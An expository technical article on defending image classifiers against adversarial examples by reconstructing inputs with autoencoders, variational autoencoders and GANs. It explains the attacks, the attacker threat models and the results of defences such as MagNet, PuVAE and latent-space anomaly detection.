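# Reconstructing Adversarial Images with Autoencoders and GANs: How It Works, What It Loses and Whether It Withstands Attack

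## Adversarial images and the idea of cleaning them before classification

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and outputs a label such as "panda" or "7". An attacker can often cause a wrong label by changing the pixels in a computed pattern too slight for a person to notice. A reconstruction defence puts a second model in front of the classifier to redraw every incoming picture. The redrawing is meant to keep the content and remove the attacker's pattern, and the classifier then labels the redrawn picture. Research papers often call this adversarial purification.

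An adversarial example $x'$ is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it while a person still sees the original content. The difference $\delta = x' - x$ between it and the clean image $x$ is the perturbation. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines the term in essentially the same way as here.

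Surprisingly small changes can fool networks that tolerate a good deal of random damage. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to images of handwritten digits until a person could hardly read them, and the network still classified 51% correctly. Perturbations computed to fool the network, about a sixteenth as large, reduced its accuracy to 0%.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attribute this to many small changes adding up. Suppose part of the network computes a weighted sum of $n$ pixels, with weights of average size $m$. An attacker who changes every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by $\epsilon m n$. For a digit of 784 pixels and weights of equal size, that is $784\,\epsilon m$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and typically shift the sum by only $\sqrt{784}\,\epsilon m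 = 28\,\epsilon m$. Goodfellow and colleagues used $\epsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, to change the label that GoogLeNet, a strong classifier of the time, gave to a photograph of a panda.

Most of the experiments on reconstruction defences use one of four public image collections:

- MNIST: handwritten digits in ten classes, each image 28 by 28 grey pixels.
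- Fashion-MNIST: the same format, with ten kinds of clothing and accessories in place of the digits.
- CIFAR-10: small colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of animals and vehicles.
- ImageNet: much larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) rate robustness as much easier to achieve on MNIST than on CIFAR-10, and much harder on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. A defence that works on MNIST's digits has therefore succeeded on the easiest of the three datasets.

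### How large a change the attacker may make

An attacker with no limits could replace the whole image, so researchers fix a budget, written $\epsilon$, and count an attack as successful only if the perturbation stays within it. The two most common measures of the perturbation's size usually assume pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The L-infinity norm, $\max_i |\delta_i|$, is the largest change to any single pixel value and doesn't limit how many pixels change. The L2 norm, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, is the Euclidean distance between the original and perturbed images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used L-infinity budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8 out of 255 brightness levels (about 0.031) on CIFAR-10. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) still reports results at both values.

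The two norms are easy to confuse, and one conversion shows how far apart they are. If an attacker changes each of MNIST's 784 pixels by the full 0.3, the L2 size of the perturbation is

$$\sqrt{784 \times 0.3^2} = 28 \times 0.3 = 8.4.$$

An L2 change of 8.4 is very large. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, needed an average of only 1.76 to turn an MNIST digit into a wrong digit picked at random (and 0.33 on CIFAR-10). Mądry and colleagues judged that perturbations of L2 size 4.5 could confuse a person. An L-infinity budget of 0.3 keeps the L2 change within 8.4, but an L2 budget of 8.4 doesn't keep the L-infinity change within 0.3. It would let the attacker flip 70 pixels from black to white, enough to erase or redraw strokes. Some papers, including the one by Szegedy and colleagues, average over the pixels before reporting an L2 figure,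 and on that scale a perturbation of 8.4 counts as 0.3.

A perturbation budget is meaningless if it is too large. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, which no classifier can label. A small norm is also only an approximation of "looks the same to a person". Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that real attackers do not work under such limits, but defend the limits because a system that fails within a small, well-defined budget will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom.

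### Three attacks

Most attacks use the gradient of the classifier's loss. Training minimizes this loss, $L(x, y)$, which is large when the classifier gives the true label $y$ a low score. An attacker uses the gradient with respect to the image $x$ to find which direction to change each pixel to increase the loss.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step, moving every pixel by the whole budget in the harmful direction:

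$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big).$$

FGSM is crude, but it works against an undefended network. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier that labelled 99.2% of clean test images correctly, and FGSM with a perturbation size of 0.3 cut that to 6.4%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size $\alpha$, recomputing the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

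If a pixel differs from its original value by more than $\epsilon$, the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ brings it back within that limit. Attackers usually start from a random point within the limit, and may run the attack from several such points and keep the best result.

The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the question round. In place of a fixed budget and the most damage possible within it, it looks for the smallest change that produces the error:

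$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot h(x + \delta), \qquad h(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

Here $Z(x')_i$ is the classifier's raw score for class $i$, and $t$ is the wrong class the attacker wants. The term $h$ stays positive until $t$ has the top score, and a search over the constant $c$ finds the smallest value for which the attack still succeeds. The margin by which $t$ must outscore every other class is set by $\kappa$. At $\kappa = 0$ the attack stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves the image at the boundary between two classes, where almost any disturbance might change the label back. Success on only those examples is therefore weak evidence that a cleaning model works.

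Such tests produce two measures. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the system labels correctly with the defence in place. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget, and it depends heavily on the attack. Mądry and colleagues produced a hardened MNIST network with a clean accuracy of 98.8%. Its robust accuracy at a budget of 0.3 was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 random starts. Each robust accuracy figure is an upper bound on accuracy under the best possible attack, which researchers usually cannot compute exactly except for small networks.

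### Redrawing the picture first

An undefended system computes $f(x)$, where $f$ is the classifier and $x$ is the image. The defended system first passes the image through a reconstruction model $g$, so it computes $f(g(x))$. *MagNet* (Meng, 2017), an early defence built on autoencoders, described an ideal $g$ as one that leaves clean images alone, or at least doesn't change how $f$ classifies them. It would also move attacked images close enough to clean ones for $f$ to label them correctly, even if it didn't recover the original pixels.

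These two demands conflict. A model that copies its input perfectly meets the first but also keeps the attacker's pattern. Turning every 7 into the same standard 7 would remove the pattern, but also whatever distinguished a particular 7 from a badly written 1.

The appeal of the scheme is mostly practical. Its main rival is adversarial training, in which the defender attacks the classifier throughout training and teaches it to classify the attacked images correctly. This requires retraining the classifier and lowers its accuracy on clean images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. A separate $g$ leaves the classifier unchanged. Meng's version needs only clean images for training and uses only the classifier's final output, so an owner could put it in front of a network that somebody else trained.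 One cleaning model could in principle serve several classifiers.

Meng raises the obvious objection that the combination $f(g(\cdot))$ is itself a classifier. Unless it agrees with human judgement nearly everywhere, it has adversarial examples of its own, and an attacker who knows $g$ can search for them with the same tools as before.

The usual reason to expect cleaning to work is the data manifold assumption. Nearly every possible arrangement of 784 grey values looks like static. The assumption is that natural images fill only a thin, curved region of the space of all images, called the manifold, and that adversarial examples lie just off it, where the classifier has seen no training data and behaves erratically. A model that has learned the manifold's shape could then move a stray image to a nearby point on it. Meng presents this as speculation among researchers, and Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues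 (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, list it as one explanation among several. The addition argument of Goodfellow and colleagues does not depend on this assumption.

Cleaning adversarial images before classification relies on three assumptions: natural images lie on a thin region of the space of possible images, adversarial examples lie off it, and the natural-looking image nearest to an adversarial example belongs to the correct class. The first is by far the most plausible, but the defence needs all three. If the first holds, some adversarial examples could still lie on the region, and even if none do, the nearest natural-looking image could belong to the wrong class.

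### Autoencoders, variational autoencoders and GANs

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. An encoder turns an image into an internal description called the latent code, and a decoder turns the code back into an image. Training minimises the reconstruction error, usually the mean squared difference between the input and output pixels. Some restriction, most often a code much shorter than the image, prevents the network from simply copying its input. The network then has to use its limited capacity to represent patterns common in the training images, so it should preserve little of a perturbation that resembles none of them.

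The variational autoencoder (VAE), which *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013) introduced, replaces the single code with a probability distribution over codes. The encoder takes an image $x$ and gives a distribution $q(z \mid x)$; the system draws a code $z$ from it, and the decoder turns that into an image. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big),$$

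which, as *Autoencoders* (2020) explains, is a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to the data. The first term rewards faithful reconstruction. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, penalises distributions that drift from a fixed, simple prior $p(z)$, typically a bell curve. Because of that penalty, a code drawn from the prior at random should also decode into a plausible image, so a trained VAE can produce new pictures as well as reproduce old ones.

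A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder. In the scheme of *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), a generator $G$ takes a vector of random numbers $z$ and puts out an image, and a discriminator $D$ takes an image and puts out the probability that it is real. The two train against each other:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\big(1 - D(G(z))\big)\big].$$

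The discriminator learns to distinguish real images from generated ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. (The word "adversarial" refers to this contest, not to adversarial examples.) In the ideal case, the generated images have the same distribution as the real ones and $D$ outputs one half for every image, though *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the usual convergence guarantees do not hold for actual neural networks.

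A GAN is not trained to reproduce a given picture, so to use one as $g$, the defender has to find a $z$ whose image $G(z)$ is close to the picture received. A defence called Defense-GAN does this by searching. The result is always in the range of the generator, the set of all images that $G$ can produce, so the search cannot find real images that are missing from that set.

### What the attacker knows

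A reconstruction defence that keeps 80% accuracy under attack may be strong or worthless, depending on what the attacker knows. An oblivious attacker does not know that $g$ exists and computes perturbations against $f$ alone. A grey-box attacker knows the design of $g$, and perhaps its training data, but not its weights. A white-box attacker knows everything except any random draws the defence has yet to make. Papers use "black-box" inconsistently. Wiyatno and colleagues use it for an attacker who can only observe the system's outputs, while Meng's black-box attacker knows the classifier completely and lacks only the parameters of the defence.

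Accuracy can differ widely between these attackers. Meng used the Carlini-Wagner attack on a version of MagNet that picks one of several autoencoders at random, and accuracy was 80% in the grey-box setting but 0% against white-box attackers.

Carlini and colleagues argue for assuming a white-box attacker by default. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. A defence may keep a secret if the defender can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for each image meet these conditions, but the architecture of $g$ does not. They call success against an oblivious attacker an "absolute bare-minimum" that does not show whether a defence will withstand later attacks.

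In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses full knowledge of a particular defence to design an attack against it. Defensive distillation, a way of retraining classifiers that doesn't involve reconstruction, shows why such attacks matter. In its first evaluation, it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then found that those attacks failed largely because the retrained network's gradients were so small that the computer rounded them to zero. They wrote attacks that avoided this problem and succeeded on every image they tried. A cleaning model can also make gradients less useful to an attacker, either because it is hard to differentiate or because it behaves randomly. Athalye and colleagues developed or adapted techniques for both cases, BPDA for the first and EOT for the second.

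For others to test a robustness claim, it has to state the accuracy, the allowed perturbation and the attacker's access. Athalye and colleagues give the example of 90% accuracy under L-infinity perturbations of at most 0.031, against an attacker with full white-box access. For a reconstruction defence, it also matters whether the attack took account of the reconstruction step $g$ or only of the classifier $f$. Running PGD on $f$ alone and then cleaning the results is an oblivious attack, however many steps it takes.

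## Autoencoders trained only on clean images

A defender who trains a reconstruction model only on clean images doesn't have to guess which attack will be used. The defender hopes that a network that has only learned to produce clean images will turn any attacked image into something close to a clean one. For autoencoders, a fairly precise mathematical argument supports this hope and also shows where it should fail.

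### Why removing noise moves an image towards the data

The restriction that keeps an autoencoder from copying its input also determines which changes it ignores. In *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, Alain and Bengio (2012) describe training as a compromise. To reconstruct two similar training images correctly, $g$ has to respond to the difference between them, but the restriction pushes $g$ to respond to its input as little as possible. The trained network therefore responds to the ways in which training images vary and mostly ignores other changes. If natural images lie on a thin manifold, reconstruction preserves movement along the manifold and mostly removes movement off it.

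A short code is one such restriction. The denoising autoencoder uses another: the trainer adds random noise to each clean image and trains the network to return the image without it. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every pixel, the objective is

$$\min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,n}\,\big\|g(x + n) - x\big\|^2, \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Many clean images could have produced a given noisy image $\tilde{x}$. The output with the lowest expected squared error is their average, weighted by how probable each one is. Tweedie's formula gives this average exactly:

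$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid \tilde{x}] = \tilde{x} + \sigma^2\, \nabla \log p_\sigma(\tilde{x}).$$

Here $p_\sigma$ is the probability density of noisy images, which is the density of clean images blurred by the noise. The gradient of its logarithm, called the score, points in the direction in which the density increases fastest. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the denoised estimate as the result of "nudging" the noisy image by $\sigma^2$ times the score. *A noise-corrected Langevin algorithm and sampling by half-denoising* (Hyvärinen, 2024) traces the result to a personal communication from Maurice Tweedie, reported by Robbins in 1956, and to an independent 1961 paper by Miyasawa.

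The proof starts from the blurred density, $p_\sigma(\tilde{x}) = \int p(x)\, \mathcal{N}(\tilde{x}; x, \sigma^2 I)\, dx$. Differentiating the Gaussian with respect to $\tilde{x}$ multiplies the integrand by $(x - \tilde{x})/\sigma^2$. Dividing the result by $p_\sigma(\tilde{x})$ turns the integral into an average over the possible clean images given $\tilde{x}$, so $\nabla \log p_\sigma(\tilde{x}) = (\mathbb{E}[x \mid \tilde{x}] - \tilde{x})/\sigma^2$.

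Alain and Bengio proved the version that matters most for autoencoders. As the noise shrinks, the blurred density approaches the real one, and the best possible denoiser satisfies

$$g^*(x) = x + \sigma^2\, \nabla \log p(x) + o(\sigma^2).$$

The correction $g^*(x) - x$ therefore points in a direction that increases the log density of clean images. *Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models* (2013) credits Vincent (2011) with an earlier form of this result, which covered only some denoising autoencoders. Alain and Bengio's theorem doesn't depend on the network's architecture, but it assumes unlimited capacity, unlimited data and perfect training.

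For example, suppose clean images follow a normal distribution along each of two directions, with a standard deviation of 1 along the first and 0.01 along the second, and the training noise is $\sigma = 0.1$. In a direction with standard deviation $s$, the best denoiser multiplies any displacement from the mean by $s^2/(s^2 + \sigma^2)$. It therefore keeps about 99% of an adversarial perturbation along the first direction and about 1% of one along the second. Better training wouldn't remove the perturbation along the first direction, because clean images also differ from one another along it.

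Another gap between the theorem and a working defence is that the objective averages over random noise, while an attacker chooses the change deliberately. On an MNIST digit, noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ has an L2 size of about $28 \times 0.1 = 2.8$, more than the 1.76 that Carlini and Wagner needed on average to get a digit misclassified, so the denoiser has been trained on changes of that size. But it can handle a few rare directions badly while barely increasing its average error, and an attacker needs to find only one of those directions.

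The noise level is also hard to set. Alain and Bengio found that with too much noise, the network learns a blurred estimate of the data density. With too little, it never trains on points far from the data and can behave strangely there. They trained denoising autoencoders on points along a two-dimensional spiral and drew the network's correction at each location as an arrow. Near the spiral, the arrows pointed to the closest arm. Farther out, a poorly trained network had arrows leading to places with no data.

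A low reconstruction error doesn't prove that an input resembles the data. Halfway between two arms of the spiral, the corrections towards each arm cancel, so the error is close to zero where data are rare. This is a problem for any defence that treats reconstruction error as a measure of distance from natural images.

### Gu and Rigazio's early warning

In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) tried denoising autoencoders on attacked images, a year after Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples. They used four MNIST classifiers and an attack modelled on the one by Szegedy and colleagues, and each classifier got at least 99% of the attacked images wrong.

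Even a Gaussian blur cut the smallest network's error on attacked images from 99.9% to 43.5%, while its error on clean images rose from 1.8% to 2.6%. Gu and Rigazio concluded that the perturbations consist mostly of fine, high-frequency detail. Autoencoders did much better than blurring. Gu and Rigazio trained one kind on clean digits with Gaussian noise, and another on attacked digits paired with their originals. The table gives the error rates on attacked images after cleaning. It also gives the average distortion, a per-pixel measure of the change an attacker needs, for the classifier alone and with the second kind of autoencoder in front.

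| Classifier | Error, no cleaning | Error, noise-trained autoencoder ($\sigma = 0.1$) | Error, attack-trained autoencoder | Distortion, classifier alone | Distortion, attack-trained autoencoder plus classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 100 units | 99.9% | 5.0% | 2.3% | 0.084 | 0.049 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 99.9% | 4.9% | 2.2% | 0.087 | 0.051 |
| Autoencoder-based | 99.6% | 11.5% | 2.7% | 0.098 | 0.043 |
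| Convolutional | 100% | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0.095 | 0.038 |

Against an oblivious attacker, a network trained without adversarial images undid roughly 90% or more of the damage. Using more noise in training worsened the results, with errors ranging from 10.0% to 16.3% at $\sigma = 0.5$.

The last two columns show the more important result, which comes from attacking the autoencoder and classifier together as one network. Gu and Rigazio found that this attack needed only 40% to 59% of the distortion required against the classifier alone, so an attacker who knew about the defence could fool the defended system more easily than the undefended one. They report the same weakness for the noise-trained autoencoder but give no figures. They suggest that because the autoencoder learns nothing about the classification task, it has its own blind spots that affect the classifier.

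They concluded that the robustness had to come from training the whole system together. Their proposal borrows from the contractive autoencoder, which penalises the sensitivity of the code to the input. This is closely related to denoising. Alain and Bengio showed that for small noise the denoising objective is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|g(x) - x\|^2 + \sigma^2 \left\|\frac{\partial g(x)}{\partial x}\right\|_F^2\right],$$

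where the second term sums the squared sensitivity of every output pixel to every input pixel. Gu and Rigazio's Deep Contractive Network applies a similar penalty to a classifier. Penalising the sensitivity of the final output to the input would be expensive to compute, so they penalise each layer's sensitivity to the layer before it:

$$L(t, y) + \sum_j \lambda_j \left\|\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial h_{j-1}}\right\|.$$

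Here $L(t,y)$ is the usual classification loss for target $t$ and output $y$, $h_j$ is the output of layer $j$, and $\lambda_j$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty increased the distortion required for an attack by 8% to 27% and raised error on clean images by at most half a percentage point, but the attack still succeeded on every image. Adding Gaussian noise to all layers during training gave nearly the same benefit on the one network used to compare the two methods. The noise raised the required distortion from 0.087 to 0.099, and the penalty raised it to 0.102.

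### MagNet: reject what is far away, redraw the rest

Meng's MagNet treats attacked images differently depending on how far they lie from clean images. Its detectors reject those that lie far away. An image that passes every detector goes to the reformer, an autoencoder that redraws it before it reaches the classifier.

The simpler kind of detector measures reconstruction error, $E(x) = \|x - g(x)\|_p$. An autoencoder trained on clean digits should reproduce a clean digit well and an unfamiliar pattern badly. Meng used both the L1 norm, which adds up differences over the whole image, and the L2 norm, which gives more weight to large differences at a few pixels.

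Small perturbations may leave the reconstruction error looking normal, so the other kind of detector asks whether reconstruction changes the classifier's opinion. It compares the class probabilities $P = f(x)$ for the received image with the probabilities $Q = f(g(x))$ for its reconstruction, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q).$$

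A confident classifier assigns nearly all the probability to one class both times, which hides any difference. Meng therefore divides the raw scores by a temperature $T > 1$ before converting them to probabilities:

$$P_i = \frac{\exp(Z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(Z_j/T)}.$$

With only two classes, if reconstruction cuts the top class's logit lead from 20 to 10, the other class's probability at $T = 1$ rises from about 0.000000002 to 0.00005, and both are close to zero. At $T = 10$ it rises from 12% to 27%. Meng ran two of these detectors on CIFAR-10, at temperatures of 10 and 40, because the lower temperature worked better on low-confidence attacks and the higher one on high-confidence attacks.

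Meng set each detector's threshold without using any attacked images. The defender decides what share of clean images the detector may wrongly reject, then uses a validation set of clean images to find the threshold that keeps to that limit. Meng allowed 0.1% for each MNIST detector. For CIFAR-10, the limit was 0.5% for the reconstruction-error detector and 1% for each divergence detector.

The autoencoders are small. The MNIST reformer's narrowest layer holds 14 by 14 values in three channels, or 588 numbers for a 784-pixel image. The CIFAR-10 version has three convolutional layers and no pooling, so it doesn't compress the image. Meng trained it to remove Gaussian noise of size 0.025, and this noise was the main reason it didn't simply copy its input.

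MagNet reduced clean accuracy from 99.4% to 99.1% on MNIST and from 90.6% to 86.8% on CIFAR-10. Against oblivious attackers, the L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced both undefended classifiers to 0%, while accuracy with MagNet was 99.5% on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10. MagNet's worst results against these attackers were 92.0% on MNIST, under a Carlini-Wagner attack that changes as few pixels as possible, and 76.3% on CIFAR-10, under an iterative L2 attack.

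In those results, Meng counts an attacked image as a success if MagNet either classifies it correctly or rejects it. This is how the system could score higher on attacked CIFAR-10 images than on clean ones, where a rejection counts as a mistake. The L-infinity budgets on MNIST were also very small, at most 0.01, where the undefended classifier still got 91.1% right under FGSM. *PuVAE* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2019) later tested MagNet's reformer without the detectors at the more usual budget of 0.3. Under FGSM it scored 26.9% with one classifier and 71.7% with another. *PuVAE* was promoting a rival defence, but the gap from Meng's results is large.

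Meng also varied the confidence $\kappa$ of the Carlini-Wagner attack, the margin by which the wrong class must win. On CIFAR-10, low-confidence examples stayed close to the data and the reformer corrected them. High-confidence examples needed larger perturbations, which the detectors caught. Accuracy dipped at intermediate confidence because the reformer was already failing and the detectors were not yet reliable. It stayed above 80%, but Meng calls the dip a window of opportunity for the attacker. On MNIST, accuracy stayed above 99% throughout.

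#### Choosing among eight autoencoders

Meng didn't expect a fixed autoencoder to withstand an attacker who knew its weights, and proposed keeping several and choosing one at random for each use. The choice helps only if a perturbation that fools one autoencoder fails on the others. To make them differ, Meng trained eight together with a loss that rewards disagreement:

$$L(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{8} \mathrm{MSE}\big(x, g_i(x)\big) - \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{8} \mathrm{MSE}\big(g_i(x), \bar{g}(x)\big),$$

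where $\bar{g}(x)$ is the average of the eight reconstructions. The first sum keeps each autoencoder accurate. The second pushes its output away from the average, with a strength of $\alpha = 0.2$. On clean images, the random choice gave 89.0% accuracy.

In the grey-box test on CIFAR-10, Meng made adversarial examples against each of eight autoencoders and tried them on all eight. When attacker and defender used the same autoencoder, accuracy was 0.0% in seven cases and 0.1% in the eighth. When they used different ones, it ranged from 90.5% to 94.1%. When the defender chose at random, accuracy was about 81%, as one would expect if the attacker guesses right one time in eight and otherwise fails.

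So the whole defence depends on perturbations not transferring between autoencoders, and the test made it hard for them to transfer. The standard attack could handle only one network, so Meng removed the detectors. Without detectors, high-confidence examples seemed unfair to the defence, so Meng set $\kappa = 0$. But high-confidence examples transfer best, as Meng acknowledges elsewhere in the paper. Meng also didn't try to find one perturbation that fools all eight autoencoders at once. Meng assumes that this isn't feasible but concedes that the good results might only reflect weak attacks, and Carlini and Wagner later defeated MagNet.

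### Variational autoencoders

A VAE draws its code at random, so the same image produces slightly different reconstructions each time. A defender therefore gets some randomness without training several networks.

PuVAE, the defence of Hwang and colleagues, also feeds a class label to the encoder and decoder. The label is unknown at test time, so PuVAE reconstructs the input once for each possible class (ten times for a digit) and passes the reconstruction closest to the input to the classifier. The training loss gives a weight of 0.01 to copying the input, 0.1 to keeping the codes near the prior, and 10 to making a separate classifier recognise the output as the right class. With these weights, the decoder produces a typical member of whichever class it receives. Choosing the closest reconstruction therefore largely determines the label before the protected classifier runs, so PuVAE is in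 effect a nearest-template classifier followed by a second classifier.

It worked well on digits and poorly on photographs. Hwang and colleagues attacked two classifiers on each dataset with four attacks, all computed without regard to the defence:

| Dataset | L-infinity budget (sign-based attacks) | Accuracy with PuVAE, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 81.3% to 92.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 45.1% to 80.6% |
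| CIFAR-10 | 0.06 | 31.7% to 36.4% |

Iterated FGSM was the strongest attack on the undefended MNIST classifiers, leaving at most 0.04% accuracy, but with PuVAE in place it did less damage than single-step FGSM. An attack tuned more closely to $f$ therefore isn't necessarily a better attack on $f(g(\cdot))$. PuVAE's advantage was speed. It cleaned 128 digits in 0.11 seconds, while Defense-GAN took 14.8 seconds because it has to run a search for each image.

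Luo and Pfister (2018), in *Adversarial Defense of Image Classification Using a Variational Auto-Encoder*, wanted to handle larger images without training a huge VAE. They cut each 299 by 299 image into patches of 16, 32 or 64 pixels a side, reconstructed each patch, and averaged the results where patches overlapped. The seams between patches made the classifier less accurate, so they smoothed the whole image afterwards, which raised accuracy by about ten percentage points on both clean and attacked images.

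Their baseline was ordinary JPEG compression, which also discards fine detail but needs no training. The VAE was clearly better on MNIST. Under their strongest FGSM attack it kept 84.5% accuracy, against 50.5% for JPEG and 40.8% without a defence. On the larger photographs, which method did better depended on the attack. When the perturbation's L2 size was about 1% of the image's, the best JPEG setting reached 86.0% and the best single VAE 80.2%. At about 17%, heavier JPEG compression reached 54.8% and the best VAE 56.3%. Luo and Pfister trained the VAE for these photographs on patches from the same 1,000 images they then tested it on, which if anything should have favoured the VAE.

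Both patch size and overlap involved a trade-off between fidelity and cleaning. The model with 16-pixel patches did better than the one with 64-pixel patches against the smallest perturbations but worse against the largest. More overlap between patches gave sharper pictures but also preserved more of the attack. Luo and Pfister's attackers had the classifier's weights but didn't know about the VAE, so these experiments can't show whether drawing the code at random hinders an attacker who knows about the VAE.

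### Changing the input until it reconstructs well

An autoencoder's output is usually blurrier than its input, and the blur costs accuracy. Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Purification using Denoising AutoEncoders*, avoid using the output at all. They keep the received image and adjust its pixels in small steps to lower the reconstruction error of a denoising autoencoder:

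$$x_{i+1} = x_i - \alpha\, \nabla_{x_i} \big\|x_i - g(x_i)\big\|^2.$$

After a dozen or so steps, they pass the adjusted image to the classifier. On CIFAR-10, using the autoencoder's output directly gave 79.0% accuracy on clean images and 36.7% under an iterative attack similar to PGD. Twelve steps of adjustment raised these to 87.9% and 63.2%. Eighteen steps removed more of the attack but also more of the picture, giving 84.3% on clean images and 70.2% under attack.

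The best variant stops adjusting once the error falls to the average for clean images, and adds a little random noise at each step. Its accuracy was 90.8% on clean images and 72.9% under attack, compared with 95.4% and 0.2% with no defence. On ImageNet, the method barely improved on the plain output (91.9% compared with 90.9% for a small budget). The ImageNet test was also lenient because it used only images that the classifier already got right, and counted a result as correct if the true class was among the top ten guesses.

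If $g(x) - x$ is roughly $\sigma^2 \nabla \log p(x)$, these steps reduce the steepness of the log density, which doesn't necessarily make the image more probable. The steepness is zero at a peak, but also at the point between two peaks where the pulls cancel, as between the arms of the spiral. An image could therefore get stuck between two classes with a very low reconstruction error.

Kalaria and colleagues tested two attacks aimed at their own method. One approximates the gradients of the repeated steps with those of a single pass through the autoencoder. The other attacks the classifier while keeping the reconstruction error low, so that the defence has little to correct. The second did more damage, cutting CIFAR-10 accuracy to 50.7%. Neither attack differentiates through the full procedure, which Kalaria and colleagues describe as non-differentiable. An attacker could in principle do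 so, because the procedure is a short, fixed series of gradient steps.

### Sparse codes

A long code can also be restrictive if nearly all of it is zero. *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, 2020) uses such a code, about ten times larger than the input. The encoder compares each 4 by 4 colour patch, which contains 48 numbers, with 500 patterns learned from clean images. It keeps the 50 strongest matches and randomly discards each of those with a probability of 95%, which leaves two or three on average. It also removes any match too weak to be trusted, and records only the sign of each remaining match, scaled by a fixed amount for each pattern.

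If no pixel can change by more than $\epsilon$, an attacker can change the match with a stored pattern $d$ by at most $\epsilon \|d\|_1$. The encoder sets its threshold at three times that amount and ignores weaker matches, so no permitted perturbation can turn a surviving positive match into a negative one. The attacker can still push matches into or out of the top 50, or across the threshold.

In their main design, Bakiskan and colleagues train a decoder together with the classifier. The decoder turns the code back into an array the size of the image but isn't trained to reproduce the picture, so the design is only loosely a reconstruction defence. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 80.06% on clean images and 61.28% under their best white-box attack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. They then built a copy with a decoder that does reconstruct the picture, attacked the copy, and tried the resulting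 images on the original. Accuracy fell to 39.53%, so the direct white-box test had overstated the defence's accuracy under attack by more than 20 points. Even so, the defence came close to three versions of adversarial training, which scored between 42% and 46% under the strongest attacks they tried on each, although it was trained only on clean images.

### Detecting attacks in the latent code

Matsumura, Tarutani and Miyaji (2026), in *Adversarial Defense Using Latent Anomaly Detection and Image Purification*, return to MagNet's combination of rejecting and redrawing. An informed attacker can keep the reconstruction error small, so their detector looks mainly at the latent code. They fix ten points in a 128-dimensional code space, one for each CIFAR-10 class, and train the autoencoder on clean images to place each code near the point for its class. A new image gets the anomaly score

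$$s(x) = \min_k \|z - c_k\|^2 + 0.1\,\|x - g(x)\|^2,$$

where $z$ is its code and $c_k$ the point for class $k$. The system rejects images whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the reconstructions of the rest to a classifier trained on reconstructed images.

The better of the two versions uses a VAE. It classified 79.47% of clean images correctly, compared with 94.40% for an ordinary classifier without the defence, and it flagged 9.19% of clean images as attacks. Against PGD aimed at the classifier alone, it either caught or correctly classified 79.34% of images. The detector contributed little to that result, since it flagged 11.08% of the attacked images, only slightly more than of the clean ones.

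Under a white-box attack with a budget of 8/255, the combined success rate was 30.28%, almost all of it from detection. The classifier got just 0.18% of the images right, so the redrawing had stopped working. With a stricter threshold that flagged about 1% of clean images, the combined rate fell to 20.13%.

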